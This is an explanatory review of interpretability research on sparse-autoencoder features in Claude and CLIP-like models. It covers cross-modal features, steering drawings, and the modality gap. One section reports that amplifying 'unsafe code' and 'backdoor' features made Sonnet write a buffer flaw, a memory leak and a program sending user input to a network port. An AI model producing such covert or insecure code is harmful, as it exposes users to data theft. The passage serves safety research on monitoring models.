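As a basic sensitivity check, the team gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. On every sentence, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. The Japanese sentence starts with a phonetic spelling of the English name, but the Chinese one uses characters that mean "golden gate", so English letters or sounds can't explain the result.

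The feature also became active for pictures of the bridge. Comparing the features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" with those most active on a picture helps show how specific this response was. For the picture, the team filtered out features that respond to almost any image.

| Rank | The word "Bridge" in the name | A picture of the bridge, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
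| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco |
| 3 | Phrases containing "Golden Gate" | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco (a separate feature) |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges | Landmarks and nature trails |

The same feature came first in both. The features for wording are not in the picture's top four, which makes sense if they respond to the words, unlike the bridge feature, which responds to the bridge itself. It is more surprising that the two San Francisco features are there, since a photograph of a bridge contains no phone numbers. They presumably represent the city, and phone numbers are one way to identify it in text.

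### Filtering out features that respond to any image

Templeton and colleagues found some features that were often strongly active on images regardless of what the images showed. They did not establish why. These features might represent something that all images share, or they might be a by-product of applying a dictionary trained on text to unfamiliar vectors, since an encoder assigns activations even to vectors that its dictionary cannot reconstruct.

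The team removed these features with a negative example, a method they also used for text. They discarded every feature that was active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, then ranked the rest by their activation on the picture of the bridge. Suppose one feature has an activation of 9 on the bridge and 8 on Swift, and another has 5 and 0. The first would rank higher without the filter, but the filter discards it because it is also active on Swift.

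Filtering with one negative picture is crude, because it keeps general features that are inactive on that picture and removes relevant features that are active on it. Venhoff and colleagues later filtered more systematically in their study of Gemma 2, excluding latents that were active on more than 5% of the study's images or on more than 0.5% of the text data used to produce the latents' descriptions.

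A portrait of a singer is also too different from a bridge to show exactly what the feature responds to. Photographs of other bridges would be a harder test, because the feature might respond to any large suspension bridge or any red one. The team showed some pictures that activated the feature strongly and a few that activated it weakly, but they did not run a controlled comparison with images that closely resemble the bridge.

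### Turning the feature up

To find out whether the feature influences Sonnet's output, the team clamped it, which means that they held its activation at a chosen value $c$. They split the activation vector $x$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one latent in the reconstruction and left the error as it was. This is equivalent to

$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

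where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's normal activation and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is its direction. In the made-up dictionary used earlier, a sentence about a bridge in fog had the activation vector (5, 4), with a value of 2 for "bridge" along the direction (1, 0). Clamping "bridge" to 20 adds 18 × (1, 0) and gives (23, 4). The team made this change at every token position, and the later layers of the model then processed the altered vectors as usual.

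When Anthropic set the bridge feature to 10 times its highest activation on the training text, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement, the model normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company also put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's description of the demonstration, when users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving over the bridge and paying the toll.

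This is good evidence that the direction affects what Sonnet writes about the bridge, although the setting was extreme. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because several related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output tended to break down, for example into one token repeated endlessly.

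The team reported no test in which they suppressed the feature while Sonnet described a photograph of the bridge, so its role in recognising pictures remains unknown. In a comparable test on text, they gave Sonnet a program with a misspelled variable name and clamped the feature for code errors to −5 times its maximum. Sonnet then gave the output that the corrected program would have produced.

### Backdoors, hidden cameras and a concealed USB drive

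A feature for a famous landmark might depend on its distinctive appearance. Features for abstract concepts are more revealing, because examples of an abstract concept in text and in pictures can differ completely.

The team found a feature for unsafe code by training a simple classifier on the dictionary's activations to separate secure programs from vulnerable ones. The feature responds to security vulnerabilities in text and to images of people bypassing security measures. Another feature responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and to pictures of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

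Both features influenced the code Sonnet wrote. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum made Sonnet write code that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a common source of security flaws, and never released the memory. Raising the backdoor feature made it write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there.

A hidden camera looks nothing like a page of code, so something more abstract must connect them. The feature may represent concealed access in general, including software backdoors, in which case "backdoor" is too narrow a name. The connection could also be looser, since articles about spyware often mention hidden cameras too. Pictures of ordinary security cameras, USB drives and jewellery would help to decide between these explanations. If an ordinary security camera activated the feature as strongly as a hidden one, the feature would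 not represent concealment.

The advertisements are weaker evidence than the other pictures because they normally contain writing, and Sonnet may have been responding to the word "keylogger" in the image. The hidden cameras and the jewellery are harder to explain this way.

Templeton and colleagues saw a practical benefit in these results, since safety researchers want tools that keep working on inputs unlike those used to build them. Features learned from text had carried over to images without extra training, though the team called this observation very preliminary. Using the backdoor feature as an alarm would also require knowing how many relevant pictures fail to activate it, which can't be estimated from the examples.

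### How much the image examples establish

The team chose the image examples by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. They had one tool that listed the images that most strongly activated a given feature and another that listed the features active on a given image. These tools are good for finding striking cases, but they cannot show how common such cases are.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features respond to the same concept in text and images, but gave no percentage. Anthropic wrote more broadly in its announcement that "These features are multimodal and multilingual", which a reader could take to mean all the millions of features. The paper's evidence supports a weaker claim, that cross-modal features exist and researchers could find several without much difficulty. The paper singles out three code-related features and describes interesting behaviour on images for only two of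 them.

Claude 3 Opus's ratings of specificity also cover only text. The team collected them for four easily interpreted features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. All four also responded to relevant images, but the team did not rate a comparable sample of images. Liao and colleagues later reported much lower scores for images than for text in Qwen2.5-VL, so a feature may not be equally specific in both.

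### Features that miss their own concept

The paper measured sensitivity only on the Wikipedia sentences, because the team had no unbiased way to collect text about a concept. Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried a method for this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results. For each of the same four features, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 text snippets and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant the feature's concept was to each one. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in each relevant snippet.

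The bridge appeared too rarely to yield enough data. The other three features were inactive in most of the snippets about their concepts, including highly relevant ones. For example, the brain-sciences feature was inactive on a passage about damaged nerve fibres that fail to grow through scar tissue, the transit feature on a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist-attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat.

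Other features were sometimes active where the brain-sciences feature was not, including one that was active near the word "brain" in many such places. Turner and colleagues suggested that several features may together represent a broad topic, each covering part of it, but they could not explain every miss this way.

Tian and colleagues found high average sensitivity in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B (0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million). This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two teams measured different things. Tian and colleagues tested latents on new texts that closely resembled the ones that already activated them, while Turner and colleagues tested them on anything that fitted the feature's name. A feature whose name is too broad can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Tian and colleagues also left out latents for which they could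 not find 15 examples in two million tokens, which would exclude most features as rare as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Features probably also miss images of the concepts they are named for. If a feature called "brain sciences" misses most text about the brain, it may also miss most pictures of brains. Nobody has published a count of these missed images for Sonnet. If a picture doesn't activate one feature, Sonnet may still connect it with text through a related feature with a different name.

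### Weak activations and the names of features

Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most. Some readers of *Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that these examples are unusual. When the bridge feature is active, its activation is usually weak, and the text is typically irrelevant to the bridge by the team's own rating scale. The transit feature activated weakly on text that included instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. By this argument, a name based on the top examples would describe the feature's most extreme behaviour and leave out what it usually does.

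Templeton and colleagues suggested several reasons why weak activations are less specific. A weak activation might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or a looser relation to it. It might also come from interference between features that are not quite at right angles, from flaws in the autoencoder or from a slightly wrong interpretation. They did not expect very weak activations to mean much. They had found that setting activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity without greatly increasing reconstruction error, and they argued that the largest activations influence the model's behavior most.

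This reply is reasonable for different activations of the same feature, since doubling an activation doubles the vector that the feature adds. But features with modest activations can still matter. The team asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played, then set features to zero one at a time to see which affected the answer, "Sacramento". The feature for California had one of the largest effects, although 96 other features were more active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

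If photographs of the bridge activated the feature at a tenth of its maximum on text, their activations would fall in the range where text often has nothing to do with the bridge. A threshold chosen to remove that unrelated text could then also remove genuine responses to pictures. The team published no distribution of activations for images, so outsiders cannot compare them with the activations for text.

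### Whether text dictionaries work on images in other models

Venhoff and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B provide some independent support, but text dictionaries do not fit image tokens in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of setup in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Image tokens again came to fit the text dictionaries in Gemma's later layers, but they did not fit at any depth in Llama 3.1 8B. The language models and their dictionaries both differed, so either could explain the different results.

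Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter to produce image tokens that the text dictionaries could reconstruct. Along with the usual loss for predicting the right words, they penalized the reconstruction error

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

where $e^l$ is an image token's activation vector at layer $l$, $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is the text autoencoder for that layer and $M$ is the set of layers they chose. The image tokens then fit the dictionaries from the start in all the models. The strongest latents also matched something in the picture more than three times as often, on average, as without the penalty.

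A latent can match an image's overall content but be most active in the wrong place, such as a "cat" latent on a patch of background. With CLIP as the image encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the image token that most strongly activated a matching latent lay within the right object's bounding box in only 20% of cases. With the image-only encoder DINOv2, the figure was 93%. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training objective, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to preserve information about each patch.

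Because the positions were accurate, they could run an experiment that is missing for Sonnet. They subtracted a latent's direction in the text dictionary from the image tokens for one object, or added the direction for a different object. In one example, the caption changed from a running dog to a running cat. Their method was 35% better at removing objects and 47% better at replacing them than the best methods that relied on the image encoder alone. A direction learned from text can thus control how a model describes part of a picture. However, they had trained the adapter to make images fit the text dictionary, whereas Sonnet's features responded to pictures without that step.

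### When the dictionary has no feature for a concept

Even the largest of the three dictionaries for Sonnet is incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each borough, they gave Sonnet a short phrase containing its name and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated that borough.

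Whether a concept has its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in text. The team checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found, for each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature. That frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is roughly one mention per million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the 4M and one per 12 million for the 34M. An animal mentioned once in every five million tokens would therefore probably have a feature only in the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

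Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. A photograph of the city might activate only one or two of the eleven, and researchers who tested only the others would wrongly conclude that Sonnet does not connect text about San Francisco with pictures of it.

The model can also represent a concept by combining features. In the team's example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. If a photograph of the city activated both, the link between image and text would exist, but a search for a single New York City feature would miss it.

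The largest dictionary may have missed most of Sonnet's features. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, noted in Anthropic's July update that this dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Sonnet had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that Sonnet has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found.

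An experiment in the September edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows that changing the dictionary's training data can fill some of these gaps. Trenton Bricken and three colleagues found few features for a specialised topic in the 34M dictionary. When they added synthetic text about that topic to the autoencoder's training data, the new dictionary contained more detailed features for it. Sonnet had not changed, so at least some of the original gaps came from the dictionary.

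A dictionary of any practical size trained only on text would also be unlikely to include features for things that are common in photographs but rarely written about, such as the blur behind a portrait or the glare of a flash on glass. Sonnet itself may represent these things well and even connect them with the few texts that describe them.

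## Faces and animals drawn in text characters and code, 2025

Claude 3 Sonnet received pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge through an image encoder, but a language model can also receive a picture as text characters or as code that draws it. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds both to the eyes in such drawings and to prose about eyes in several languages.

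The short report by Tarng and colleagues appeared in the October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, whose editors ask readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues call the features cross-modal, though every input in the study was text. The features respond both to words that describe an eye and to symbols that draw one.

### A face in four lines of code

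Pictures made of keyboard characters, known as ASCII art, use each character for its shape. An @ sign can be an eye, and a pair of slashes the sides of a forehead. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates for a browser to draw. Without some of its colours and line widths, the smiley from the study's steering experiments looks like this:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="45" fill="yellow"/>
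<circle cx="35" cy="40" r="5"/>
<circle cx="65" cy="40" r="5"/>
<path d="M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60" stroke="black" fill="none"/>
```

The canvas is 100 units wide and 100 high, and vertical coordinates increase downwards. The first line draws the head, a circle of radius 45 around the centre. The next two draw the eyes, and the last draws the mouth, a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) that bends towards the point (50, 80). At a fraction $t$ of the way through, the curve is at

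$$(1-t)^2\,(30, 60) + 2t(1-t)\,(50, 80) + t^2\,(70, 60)$$

The curve's midpoint is (50, 70), which is 10 units below the corners of the mouth, so the face smiles. Changing the 80 to 60 would make the mouth straight, and changing it to 40 would make it a frown. The code has no labels for the face, eyes or mouth, and it draws the head and the eyes with the same command.

In ASCII art, two characters that touch vertically are a whole line apart in the sequence of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks layout in a simpler case, prose with lines of a fixed width. Some features track the number of characters in the current line, and others track the line width. Together they activate features for the number of characters remaining, which the model compares with the length of the predicted next word. If a 50-character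 line already has 42 characters, an eight-letter word will not fit after the space, so the model starts a new line. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for one character count with that for another, the model broke the line in a different place.

Tarng and colleagues have no comparable explanation for drawings. They did not investigate how slashes and @ signs, or circles and coordinates, come to activate a feature for eyes.

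### One feature for described and drawn eyes

The team had Claude draw smileys in text characters and in code, and removed every comment or description that might identify the face or its parts. They then looked at which features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer. One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings, especially the right eye, and on written descriptions of eyes.

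The researchers found similar features in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, both for parts such as ears and mouths and for whole cats and dogs. In Sonnet 4.5's base model, the version before training to act as an assistant, the same features for eyes, nose and mouth were active on the code that draws a dog and on the ASCII face. On Simon Willison's well-known test drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, they found features for the bicycle, its wheels and the bird's feet, and one for soft or fluffy textures on the wings.

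A model could learn these connections from text alone. *ASCIIBench* (2025) points out that the data used to train text-only models includes ASCII art. People often post such drawings with a title, and programmers label the parts of an SVG in comments. It is unclear whether Claude learned the connections this way, because Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, and Tarng and colleagues do not say how much training on images either model had received. Repeating the experiment on a model trained only on text would show whether images are necessary.

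The team also did not report testing these features on photographs. The feature for eyes might respond to a photograph of an eye, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did to photographs of the bridge, or photographs might activate a different feature. They did not count how many features behave this way, examine a random sample of them, or measure how many drawn eyes the feature misses.

Tests suggest that models recognize ASCII art unevenly. The benchmark *ASCIIEval* tests whether models can identify the subjects of ASCII drawings. The best commercial models exceeded 70% accuracy in some categories when they received the drawings as text, and GPT-5 did best overall. Accuracy also depended on the length of the drawing. No model benefited from receiving the same drawing as both text and an image, which is surprising if the two inputs activate the same concepts and each can fill gaps in the other.

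### Why the order of the code matters

An @ sign has many uses, so a feature for eyes should be active on it only when it is part of a face. Tarng and colleagues tested how much of the face had to come before the eyes for the feature to activate. In the ASCII drawing, one underscore for the top of the head, the slashes of the forehead and the two @ signs were enough, and in the SVG, one circle for the head was enough. When the team moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing in the text, the activation disappeared, even though a complete face followed.

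The simplest explanation is that a language model like Claude reads from left to right. Its activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so at an @ sign in the first line they can't reflect the rest of the face. Another possible reason for the SVG result is that later shapes cover earlier ones, so a yellow head drawn after the eyes would hide them. The left-to-right explanation applies to both formats, and the dog drawings support it.

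The code for the dog used four circles for its eyes and pupils. When the team moved the code for one eye circle ahead of the torso, which had been the first shape, the feature mostly stopped activating on that circle but stayed active on the other three. The ears and nose also activated the feature somewhat. In a second dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature until the team moved it after them. This dog also makes it less likely that the features respond only to the way Claude writes drawings.

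The mouth feature was most active on the left jowl, one of the curves that form the dog's mouth. It was also slightly active at the start of the line for the tail, which uses the same kind of command, but this activity stopped once the coordinates began. The numbers apparently helped to distinguish a tail from a mouth. When the team moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the feature mistakenly became most active on the dog's red collar and stayed active through to the bell.

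Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. They could not tell whether the collar activated the feature because a rounded red rectangle looks like a mouth or because it was close to the eyes, either in the code or in the drawing. Making the collar blue without moving it would test the effect of colour, and moving its line of code without changing its coordinates would test the effect of its position in the code.

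A similar test could show whether the features depend on geometry at all. The four-line smiley is a common pattern in code, and a model might learn that two small circles after a large yellow one are usually eyes, wherever they are. Moving both small circles below the mouth would keep the order of the code, but the result would no longer look like a face. The study includes no such test. Tarng and colleagues write that the eyes feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was sensitive to the circles' colour, but later that the features in both models were resilient to changes in colour and radius, which is hard to reconcile. Without measurements, readers can't tell how large either effect was.

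### Recognising a smile and producing one

A feature that responds to a smile in the input does not necessarily make the model draw one. Tarng and colleagues distinguish perceptual features, which respond to tokens related to a concept, from "motor neurons", their term for features that make related words more likely in the output. One motor neuron, the "say smile" feature, is active on tokens that often come just before the word "smile". On the ASCII face, it was active just before the mouth.

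Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already measured this difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they first found the 20 tokens it most directly promotes, much as Schwettmann and colleagues had done for neurons in GPT-J. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and calculated

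$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

before and after. Here $p$ is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, $r$ is that token's rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase. A feature that raises one of its tokens from almost zero to a probability of 0.8, and to the top of the ranking, scores about 0.8.

Few features scored highly on both measures. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between tended to have low scores on both. One feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature for "hair", with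 an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Selecting features by output score improved steering two- to threefold on a standard benchmark, although asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

For drawings, Tarng and colleagues likewise found that motor features steered better than perceptual ones. They gave Sonnet 4.5's base model the code for the smiley and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew almost the same face, with the mouth slightly lower. They then steered it with features they had identified from plain sentences about smiles, eyes, cats and other subjects.

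Lowering the "say smile" feature produced a frown, and lowering it about half as much made the mouth straight. The same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Raising "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and raising "say wrinkles" added wrinkles, while the bold colours and round shapes of the original remained. Willison describes other features that turned the smiley into a unicorn, an owl or a lion.

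These results are stronger evidence than the activations alone, because a direction found in prose changed a drawing. They also show that the feature does more than promote a word. Drawing a frown requires different coordinates, and making the word "smile" less likely does not change those directly, so later layers must convert the feature's activity into geometry. However, the team reported no success rates or comparison with random features, and they tested mostly concrete subjects. They left open whether a feature for an artistic style would also work.

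They also asked whether the model pictures and plans a drawing before writing the code. Sonnet 4.5 shows evidence of such planning with words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method for finding the direction that makes the model more likely to say a given word, now or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the "fight" direction with the one for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. A similar test for drawings would replace the direction for "smile" with the one for "frown" before the model wrote the first circle, then check whether the whole face changed.

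### Predicting which features will steer

Tarng and colleagues asked what else distinguishes the features that are useful for steering, and whether researchers could find them automatically. Two members of the team returned to this question in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), published in the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*. It starts with two features for green that had similar top examples and promoted similar words. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red.

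They differed in which later features they affected. The first was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software, and the second to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The team therefore predicted that the first would matter for a question about green's hex code. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

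To test the idea more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the team scored the correct one's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
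|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ranking by top examples alone was barely better than guessing. Adding the later features helped, but in a group of five, a score of 0.355 still puts the correct feature between second and third place. With only ten groups, the exact figures are uncertain. *Look Before You Steer* found another partial predictor in Gemma 2, which is how closely other directions in the dictionary surround a feature's direction. Its rank correlation with how much steering the feature needed was up to 0.55 in absolute value.

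These findings only partly answer the October question. Researchers can now narrow down the candidates, but they still have to steer with each one to find out what it does. Goel and colleagues also didn't test drawings, where the choice of feature could be especially important because SVG code can specify a colour by name or hex code. The feature that changes a written answer from "green" to "red" might therefore leave a green circle unchanged.

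## One shared feature or two matched ones, 2025 and 2026

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet learned from text alone, but some of their latents also responded to images. By 2025, researchers were also training dictionaries on images and text together, mostly for CLIP and similar models, and found that most latents responded to only one of the two. In 2026, two groups gave opposing explanations. One argued that the models have shared features that ordinary dictionary training fails to find. The other argued that a model represents a concept along one direction for images and another for text, so a dictionary is correct to have two latents for it.

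### The modality gap

Both accounts build on an older observation that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap and traced it to two causes. A deep network's embeddings all fall within a narrow cone even before training, so two encoders with different random weights start with separate cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

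A made-up space with three coordinates, for "cat", "dog" and modality, shows how CLIP can work despite the gap:

- cat photograph: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- dog photograph: (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- cat caption: (0.8, 0, −0.6)
- dog caption: (0, 0.8, −0.6)

The cat photograph is closer to the dog photograph, with a similarity of 0.36, than to its own caption, with a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. But CLIP's loss only compares images with captions. The cat photograph's similarity with the dog caption is −0.36, which is 0.64 lower than with its own caption. The modality coordinate subtracts 0.36 from both caption similarities, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. It does use up some of each vector's fixed length, but a lower temperature can compensate for that.

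Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, simulated an ideal case without the separate starting cones or the other proposed causes, and a gap remained after training. They therefore attribute it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training, mismatched pairs and biased training data, and notes that most studies tested their explanation on only a small number of pairs.

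### The modality split

A dictionary could represent the gap with a few latents for "this is an image" and "this is text" and use shared latents for everything else. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found something quite different. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of captioned photographs and their captions from each of four models. Three of these, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, have separate encoders for images and text. The fourth, AIMv2, learned by predicting sequences. For each latent $i$, the team compared its average activation on images with its average activation on text:

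$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{img}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{img}} + \bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{txt}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the latent responds only to images, 0 means only to text, and 0.5 means equally to both. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some latents scored near 0.5, but when the team weighted each latent by its average activation, which they called its energy, almost all of the weight was on single-modality latents.

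This result held across training runs. The team trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SigLIP2 from different random starting points and matched up their directions. The 512 latents that accounted for about 99% of the total activation had a similarity of 0.92, although the average across all latents was only 0.16. Varying the training data from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many latents each modality had, but not which latents were strongest. The unstable latents were those for rare things such as yaks.

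A latent can respond to a single modality even if its direction is almost unrelated to modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier to separate images from text, and a substantial number did barely better than chance. They attribute the single-modality responses to the sparsity rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents. Suppose a latent for red gets a raw score of 0.50 on photographs of red things and 0.45 on captions about them, and the cutoff is 0.47. The latent will be active for all of the photographs and none of the captions, so its modality score will be 1 even though its raw scores differ by only 0.05. A modality score therefore cannot establish that a concept has two directions.

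If most latents respond to one modality, CLIP must match pictures with captions through pairs of different latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured each pair's contribution with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\,\mathrm{img}}\, z_j^{\,\mathrm{txt}}\right]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is large if latent $i$ is active on an image when latent $j$ is active on its caption, and the second is large if their directions are similar. A visual latent for surfboards, for example, had bridges to a cluster of latents for related descriptions. Apart from the autoencoder's error and offsets, the bridge scores add up to the average dot product between images and their own captions, so they show where that similarity comes from. But the scores leave out mismatched pairs, so two latents that are active on nearly every input would have a high bridge score without helping CLIP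 choose the right caption.

### What single latents in an image encoder represent

Training on images alone avoids the split and shows what the visual latents represent. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, did this for CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs. A unit's monosemanticity score is the average DINOv2 similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. In every layer they tested, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in dictionaries no wider than the layer, and 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times as wide.

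The team also asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two sets' scores were far apart. High-scoring latents represented things like koala close-ups and hockey scenes. The score probably favours concepts with a consistent appearance, because it relies on an image-only encoder. A latent for hidden surveillance devices, which can look like almost anything, might score poorly.

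Changing these latents also changes the text a model writes. Pach and colleagues inserted a dictionary between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA, then gave the system a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a latent for pencils, the poem began to mention the attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. When they suppressed a latent for knives, the description of a photograph no longer mentioned knives but still included the strawberries and the cutting board. In a larger test, they raised 1,000 latents one at a time and asked for a one-word answer. The average similarity between the answer and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random labels score 0.185 on this measure, and correct labels score 0.283.

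The pencil latent is in a part of the system that never receives text tokens, so it is not a cross-modal feature. The language model connects it to the word. Steering text with a visual feature therefore does not show that text and images share the feature.

### The argument for shared features

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that the split is largely a failure of the dictionary. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so good reconstruction is no guarantee of finding the model's real features. They propose an additional criterion, the Iso-Energy (equal-energy) assumption. If latent $k$ represents a concept that images and text truly share, its average squared activation should be the same in both:

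$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z_k^{\,\mathrm{img}})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(z_k^{\,\mathrm{txt}})^2\right]$$

To favour such latents, they add a term to the training loss. For a batch of $b$ images with their captions, with each list of activations scaled to length 1, it is

$$-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} z_n^{\,\mathrm{img}} \cdot z_n^{\,\mathrm{txt}}$$

The loss falls when an image and its caption activate the same latents. This is stricter than the assumption, which concerns only averages and does not require each image to match its own caption. The weight $\beta$ is small, around 0.0001. The autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next.

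The team first tested the penalty on synthetic data with known features, some shared and some limited to one modality. They measured how closely the use of the learned latents matched that of the true features. When the shared features had identical directions in both modalities, the penalty raised matching accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, making the assumption false, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty.

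The team then trained dictionaries on a million embeddings from each of six models. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the penalty, then the figure with it. The alignment ratio is the image-text alignment due to shared latents divided by that due to single-modality latents. The last column shows how much recall fell in retrieval tests after the team removed the single-modality latents.

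| Model | Variance explained | Alignment ratio | Loss of recall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.9%, 83.7% | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.3%, 78.7% | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 75.4%, 74.2% | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 75.5%, 74.7% | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 78.8%, 78.4% | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 88.4%, 88.5% | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 |

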